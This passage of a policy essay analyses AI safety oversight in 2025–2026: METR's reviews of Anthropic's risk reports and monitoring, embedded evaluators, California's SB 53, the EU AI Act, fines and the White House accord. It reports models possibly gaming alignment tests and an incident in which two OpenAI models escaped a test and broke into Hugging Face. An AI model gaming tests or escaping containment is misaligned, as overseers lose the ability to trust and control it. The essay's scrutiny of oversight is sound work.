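A company can follow its framework exactly and still run a high risk if the safeguards do not work. The most detailed outside evidence on whether they work comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since a pilot in October 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for that pilot.

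In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, and agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research in question, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

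The next report, in August, raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this case in eight claims, which rest on three main grounds:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour.
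- If a model is misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic rates this "likely" for misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" for misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's training against misalignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was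 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Both times, METR agreed with Anthropic largely because of what the models could not yet do. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and it provides little evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes. METR also had only the internal risk report to work from, so it could criticise the reasoning but had little means of checking the facts.

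METR saw far more for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where it called a figure above 2 plausible. Readers with only the public version could not have known this. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more.

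According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR did publish its main conclusions and explain where they depended on redacted material. In the October review of misalignment, by contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing, although it had the right to veto the whole document, probably because METR had seen less. An evaluator with deeper access learns more trade secrets, so the company has more reason to redact.

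### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

Outside testers used to get a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and nobody can learn about those procedures by testing the model alone. For similar reasons, METR (2026) favours assessing a whole company periodically over assessing one model at release.

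Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to a company similar to an employee's, are meant to close this gap. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. Both companies also agreed to use outside evaluators under that autumn's White House accord.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that METR's team had started. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept the right to require some redactions. It also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on narrower terms.

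OpenAI had recently let METR test the monitoring of its internal AI agents, and METR had found gaps. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it cannot publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access | Sensitive information that Anthropic requires it to redact |
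| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | Confidential information that OpenAI redacts, and anything from conversations with staff that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | Non-public information that OpenAI redacts, and any result about an internal-only model |

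OpenAI cannot demand a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. These are real protections, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request to see more, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought that Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, seemed to be doing something close to contract work.

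The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction. Embedded evaluators are supposed to identify dangers before release, yet Transluce can report publicly only on models that OpenAI has already released. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, though the public would have to trust that it had.

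The pilots are also short. Transluce has six weeks from early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. OpenAI can drop an evaluator without breaking an agreement by letting the pilot lapse, although it and Transluce intend to run a broader assessment in early 2027. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR would have no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Anthropic has since given up its veto over publication, which answers part of this criticism, but METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

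Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Some safeguards address financial ties. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But capture can also occur without money. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it has kept its judgement so far, but friendships and the wish to be invited back could still soften a later report.

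Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make precise claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Even an evaluator with full access and no conflicts of interest would have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that many researchers can debate it, which conflicts with the companies' wish to redact.

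Embedded evaluators have only some of what tripartism would give a public interest group. They see part of the company's information, and Transluce also has something like a place at the table because it can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. But the published terms give no evaluator the power to stop a training run, demand a document or bring a case. The companies also choose their evaluators, so a rival group cannot replace one that a firm has won over unless the firm agrees. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but those supervisors answer to an agency that can punish the bank.

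In the enforcement game, catching more evasions changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm is penalised for them. Embedded evaluators can improve detection, but they do not impose penalties. Where no regulator will, the penalty has to come from customers, employees or legislators who read the evaluator's report, and they cannot react to what the company has redacted.

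## Laws, fines and the White House accord, 2025 to 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American law to specifically punish AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

### What California requires

The main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does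 over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and use of outside assessors.

A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish the framework, fails to report a critical safety incident, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case.

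The act therefore includes two parts of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, because companies write their own rules and the law punishes breaches. It does not require government approval of those rules. The act lists subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum safeguards, and no official can send back a weak draft. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The act would probably have allowed Anthropic's change in May 2025, when the company narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet it.

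Braithwaite also wanted an internal compliance group whose director had to tell the government when managers overruled it. SB 53 instead relies on employees choosing to take the risk of reporting, though it gives them strong protection. Staff responsible for safety risks can report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, and can sue if the company retaliates. If they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

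The public learns less than the state does, because companies send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the act exempts these summaries from public records requests. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model hacked an outside company without hurting anyone, the incident might not have to be reported, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

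California's lawmakers had considered stronger rules. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required annual independent audits and set penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. An early draft of SB 53 also included outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

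### The Codex complaint and OpenAI's second framework

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The group argued that the company's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not put in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

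The dispute shows why approval matters. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and was the first to interpret it. An agency reviewing the framework in advance could have asked for clearer wording, whereas the Attorney General can only argue about what the sentence means after a release.

On May 28, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework the company keeps under the European Union's code of practice. The document sorts model abilities into tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model is in the second tier if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is in the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. If the risk remaining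 after safeguards is above what OpenAI judges acceptable, the company will not release the model until it has reduced that risk.

The law has both widened and narrowed OpenAI's promises in the new document. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier, but harmful manipulation is one of the new document's four risk categories because the European code covers it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no tiers for it.

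The narrowing comes from OpenAI having two documents. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices beyond what the law requires. But if the Governance Framework alone is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not count as a failure to comply. The company would still be liable for materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. This kind of law gives firms an incentive to put only minimal commitments in the enforceable document and more ambitious ones elsewhere.

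### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating it down to something close to California's law. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates a specialist oversight office, which California lacks, within the state's financial regulator.

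The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework and give the full text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in another way.

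| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and report incidents | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
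| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The AI Office does not approve a framework before a company uses it, but its powers resemble an enforcement pyramid. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures, impose fines and require a company to take a model off the market. 高 (2026) lists these powers article by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

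So far the AI Office has stayed near the base of the enforcement pyramid. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision during that year as very cooperative. On August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their safety duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which outsiders can prompt a case but cannot bring one themselves.

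The EU's AI Office may still learn of incidents late. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

### What a fine is worth

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. The quarter had 92 days, so the company took in

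$17 billion ÷ (92 × 24 × 60) ≈ $128,000 a minute.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million therefore equals about eight minutes of revenue. If a company of this size broke its framework to release a model early, and the release raised its revenue by 1 percent, the extra revenue would match the fine in about 13 hours. Revenue is not profit, however. Repeated violations could also bring repeated fines, although the act does not specify how to count a breach that lasts for weeks.

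The European maximum is much larger. Three percent of a year's revenue is about eleven days' worth, and at Anthropic's third-quarter rate it comes to

0.03 × 4 × $17 billion = $2.04 billion.

But the AI Act bases fines on turnover in the previous financial year, which helps a company that is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A year's revenue at that rate would allow a fine of up to $168 million, less than the company's revenue for one day a year later. The power to remove a model from the European market does not have this weakness, because the company's loss grows with its sales.

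The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, warns that companies risk whistleblower suits and lost goodwill among AI users, in addition to legal penalties. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its investors could also sue over misleading statements. These costs could easily exceed $1 million, but nobody can set them in advance or match them to the seriousness of a breach. Reputational pressure is also uneven. On September 29, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

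Government buyers could make compliance with a framework a condition of their contracts, which would put large sums at stake. But procurement can also weaken state rules, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

### The White House accord

Also on September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control and audit:

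1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and should keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

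The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law, but creates no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord's supporters see that as its strength. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. These supporters have a good argument. The accord brought in rivals that disagree sharply about safety, and did so faster than Congress could have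 passed a law. Its second layer also resembles Braithwaite's compliance group, and the fourth makes particular directors responsible for what that group finds.

But the company appoints the internal team and hires the auditor, and the reports go to its own board. Braithwaite's group was backed by government inspectors. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of campaign groups argued in a letter published by ARI (2026) that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." The coalition asked the Senate for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start."

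A mathematical model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2021) helps to show when such pledges work. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have succeeded for others. Two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer moves at normal speed, while an unsafe one moves s times as fast but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

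The conflict is easiest to see if the prize is so large that other costs and benefits hardly matter. Set its value per round at normal speed to 1. Two safe developers share it and get ½ each. Two unsafe ones get s(1 − p)/2 each on average. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe one gets s(1 − p) and the safe one gets nothing. Developers are better off all being safe when

½ > s(1 − p)/2, that is, p > 1 − 1/s.

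Whether safety spreads is a different matter. A developer equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being safe only if

½ + 0 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, that is, p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners doubles a developer's speed, the two thresholds are 50 and about 83 percent. Between those thresholds, all the developers would be better off if everyone were careful, but cutting corners still prevails.

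Punishing every unsafe developer solves this problem but can suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore modelled a scheme in which developers choose whether to commit to safety and are punished only if they commit and then break their word. They found that this led to socially beneficial outcomes across the short races they studied, whether other developers or an institution imposed the punishment. The accord relies on voluntary commitments but has no such punishment for breaking them. The model may also overstate the benefits of voluntary schemes, because it assumes that a disaster harms the careless developer, whereas a real one could kill people who had no part in the race.

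The White House has since added a deadline, which at least makes any delay visible. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

The administration may also have an informal power near the top of the pyramid. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that in June Trump signed an order asking companies for early access to their models, with a voluntary review of 30 days instead of the 90 in an earlier version. By December, Hashim and colleagues described the administration's approach as, in effect, approval before release. If so, the government can delay a dangerous model without a licensing law. But it had kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked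 the president to publish it. If the rules are secret, companies cannot know what conduct will lead to a delay, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

### Proposals for the missing rungs

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, could provide a step between persuasion and a ban. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that advertises safeguards it does not use could face a case even where no AI law applies. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and enforcement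 based on deception could lead companies to promise less.

Congress has moved towards stronger powers during the year. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would set uniform national standards, with risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

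By December 4, there were three main proposals, none of them law: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. As Hashim and colleagues explain, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They would add different rungs:

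- **FRONTIER** is the least prescriptive. It would put a blocking power above the companies' own rules but set no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR** would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. The government would no longer have to wait for a breach, which matters most where the first breach could be catastrophic.
- **SAFE AI** would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

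Unlike the embedded evaluators who started work that autumn, government evaluators would keep their access even if a company let an agreement lapse. Liability would also make up for California's small fines, since damages rise with the harm done, but it would help less with a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

Amodei set out five principles for legislation in the November essay that announced Anthropic's training pause. SB 53 has begun to impose a legal duty to examine dangers, and risk assessment requirements would strengthen it. Testing and auditing would check the companies' conclusions, and a law requiring embedded evaluators would make their access permanent. The other two principles belong higher on the regulatory pyramid. One is speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without human direction, and the other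 is rules to pace the frontier as a whole. Both resemble the fixed limits that Braithwaite wanted to be non-negotiable. The force of all five principles would depend on the penalties Congress attached to them.

Anthropic had recently been lobbying in the other direction. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei's principles would require more than the draft bill, but he presents them as an early outline, and a company commits itself to less by endorsing a speed limit in an essay than in a bill.
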